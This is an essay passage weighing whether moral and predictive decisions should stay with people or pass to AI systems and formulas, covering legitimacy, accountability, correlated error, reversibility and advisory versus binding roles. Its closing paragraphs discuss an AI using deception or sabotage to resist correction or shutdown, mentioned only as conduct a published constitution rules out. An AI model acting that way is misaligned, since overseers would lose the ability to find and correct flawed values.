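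The case for reserving decisions to people therefore needs some other support, and legitimacy is the most promising. The Denver city council had no special insight into how to weigh an officer's safety against a suspect's, but residents had elected it to make such choices and could vote it out. A council can have the right to make a decision even if someone wiser would make it better. But this argument supports only people who have been given that authority, not humans in general. Nobody elected the engineers who choose the values for a system that millions of people will use, so on grounds of legitimacy, their claim to decide is not much stronger than the system's. An elected body may also choose to be bound by a formula, as Denver's council in effect did when it accepted the bullet.

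Accountability is a more direct argument for leaving decisions to people. A parole board can be sued, questioned or dismissed, while punishing a computer program would be pointless. The program's developers can be held responsible, but they may be far away and may not have foreseen the decision. Accountability is less useful if nobody keeps records. For years Pennsylvania's interviewers in effect decided who left prison, but it was hard to hold them accountable for ratings that nobody had compared with the results. An explicit rule can also make people more accountable. In 1970 Dawes suggested that a committee at the University of Oregon divide fellowship cuts using a points system based on each department's merit and need. Somebody objected that human judgment can't be systematised, but six months later the committee adopted such a system because it had realised that it couldn't defend cuts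 based on intuition, either politically or ethically.

People also worry that one system's error would be repeated everywhere. Suppose 100 hospitals each decide how to treat a certain kind of patient, each has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and their errors are unrelated. About ten hospitals will be wrong, and there is practically no chance that all of them will be. If they all follow one AI system with the same 10 per cent chance of error, either all of them are right or all of them are wrong. The average number of mistakes is ten in both cases, but when the hospitals decide separately, the 90 that do things differently can alert the other ten. A mistake made everywhere at once may also be much harder to recover from. However, developers can correct a single system everywhere in a day, and human institutions often share their errors, as the inquisitors did.

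The argument from correction is that people should keep the power to change their minds. Suppose handing a decision to a machine has a 90 per cent chance of a gain of 1 and a 10 per cent chance of a loss. If people can reverse the handover quickly, the loss might be 1, and the expected result is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If they can't, the loss might be 50, and the expected result is 0.9 − 5 = −4.1. The machine is equally likely to be right in both cases, but the expected result is positive only if people can reverse the handover.

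However, people can correct only the mistakes they notice. A parole board that tries a new table can count the failures after a year. A hospital that follows a machine's recommendations on when to stop treatment has no similar count, and its staff may get used to the new practice. They would have to rely on complaints from families, arguments from dissenters and their own second thoughts, which are weak evidence but better than none. The power to reverse a decision is therefore most useful where people also protect dissent. The same argument applies against irreversible decisions that people make without machines, such as adopting a constitution that no later generation can amend.

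The case against reserving decisions for people starts from the harm that human error does. If the bail simulations are roughly right, judges jailed many people who could have been released without any rise in crime. These mistakes go unnoticed because nobody finds out what the jailed people would have done if released. A machine's mistakes tend to get more attention. Dawes recalls that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using Goldberg's rule for diagnosing psychosis because it made obvious errors, although neither he nor Goldberg knew of any clinician who did better. A cautious official who keeps a decision for people may feel that she has avoided a risk, but she has still accepted the familiar risk of human error.

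The fact that people have always decided moral questions isn't evidence that they do it well either. Nothing else could decide them, so human judgment was never tested against an alternative. Moral traditions that have survived centuries of criticism may deserve some respect, but slavery also survived for a long time, so survival is weak evidence that a practice is right.

When neither people nor machines have a track record on moral questions, whichever side must prove that it is better will lose, so neither should always bear the burden of proof. Because some mistakes are easier to correct than others, a more reasonable rule may be to demand more proof from whoever proposes the change that is harder to undo. A hospital could let an AI system comment on its ethics cases on fairly weak evidence, since it can end the arrangement at any time. It should want much stronger evidence before it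 abolishes its ethics committee, because it might not be able to assemble another with any experience. For the forecasts used in these decisions, the burden has already shifted to people. A parole board that rejects a well-tested table for predicting reoffending should have to show that its own forecasts are better.

### Advice, defaults and binding verdicts

A forecast can also serve as a default, between advice and a full override. A parole board, for example, might have to follow the table's forecast unless it gives written reasons for departing from it.

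Whether people should be able to override a formula's forecast depends mostly on how well they can spot its mistakes, and they are usually worse at this than they expect. Dawes knew of four universities that compromised by using a formula to reject the weakest applicants and letting a committee choose among the rest. The formula's rejections were final, which limited the damage the committee could do.

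Advice on moral questions needs the least justification. A machine can help a doctor by reminding her of a consideration she had forgotten, even if its overall recommendations are no better than her own judgment, because she can judge the consideration for herself. But advice can end up determining the decision. Pennsylvania's interviewers only made recommendations, but the parole board almost always followed them. A hospital that wants its doctors to keep deciding could have them write down their own view before they see the machine's advice, and check from time to time how often they disagree with it, because if they never do, the machine is making the decisions.

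People tend to accept defaults because overriding them takes extra work. That is useful when the default is a well-tested forecast, but when it is a moral verdict, most of the verdicts will probably stand whether or not they are right. A moral default therefore needs nearly as much support as a binding verdict. Researchers also can't score the overrides, since there is no outcome to compare them with. They can check whether doctors who override the machine's verdict give the same reasons in similar cases, which would at least distinguish principled overrides from arbitrary ones.

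Alternatively, people could decide by default, and the machine could trigger a second review but not change the result. The review takes some time, but it catches some errors even if the machine is only occasionally right. This wouldn't suit an emergency ward, where delay can be as harmful as a wrong decision.

Binding verdicts are easiest to defend when people have chosen the values and can repeal the rule. A legislature that decides a wrongful detention is four times as bad as a missed offence, and then requires parole boards to follow the resulting threshold, overrules the boards but keeps control of the aims. Letting a machine choose that ratio, however, would require both evidence that it weighs liberty against safety better than people do and an argument that better judgment gives it the right to decide.

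Anthropic's 2026 constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, lets Claude give advice and, within limits, refuse to act. Anthropic accepts that Claude may come to see some ethical questions more clearly than people do, and hopes Claude would then help people see further through honest argument. For now, the company also asks Claude to give human oversight priority over its own broader ethical judgment. Claude may disagree openly and decline to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not use deception or sabotage to stop people from correcting it or shutting it down. The company's main reason is that training is imperfect, so a model could have bad values without anyone, including the model, knowing it.

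This reason for letting people overrule Claude doesn't depend on people being better moral judges. If Claude's values are good, people lose something whenever they wrongly reject its advice, but they keep the ability to discover and correct its values if they are bad. That is a sensible bet as long as losing this ability would be much worse than losing some good advice, and people would notice at least some of the signs that something was wrong. It becomes a worse bet if the people in charge use their control to do harm, since an AI system that only argues and refuses could do little to stop them from finding another way.
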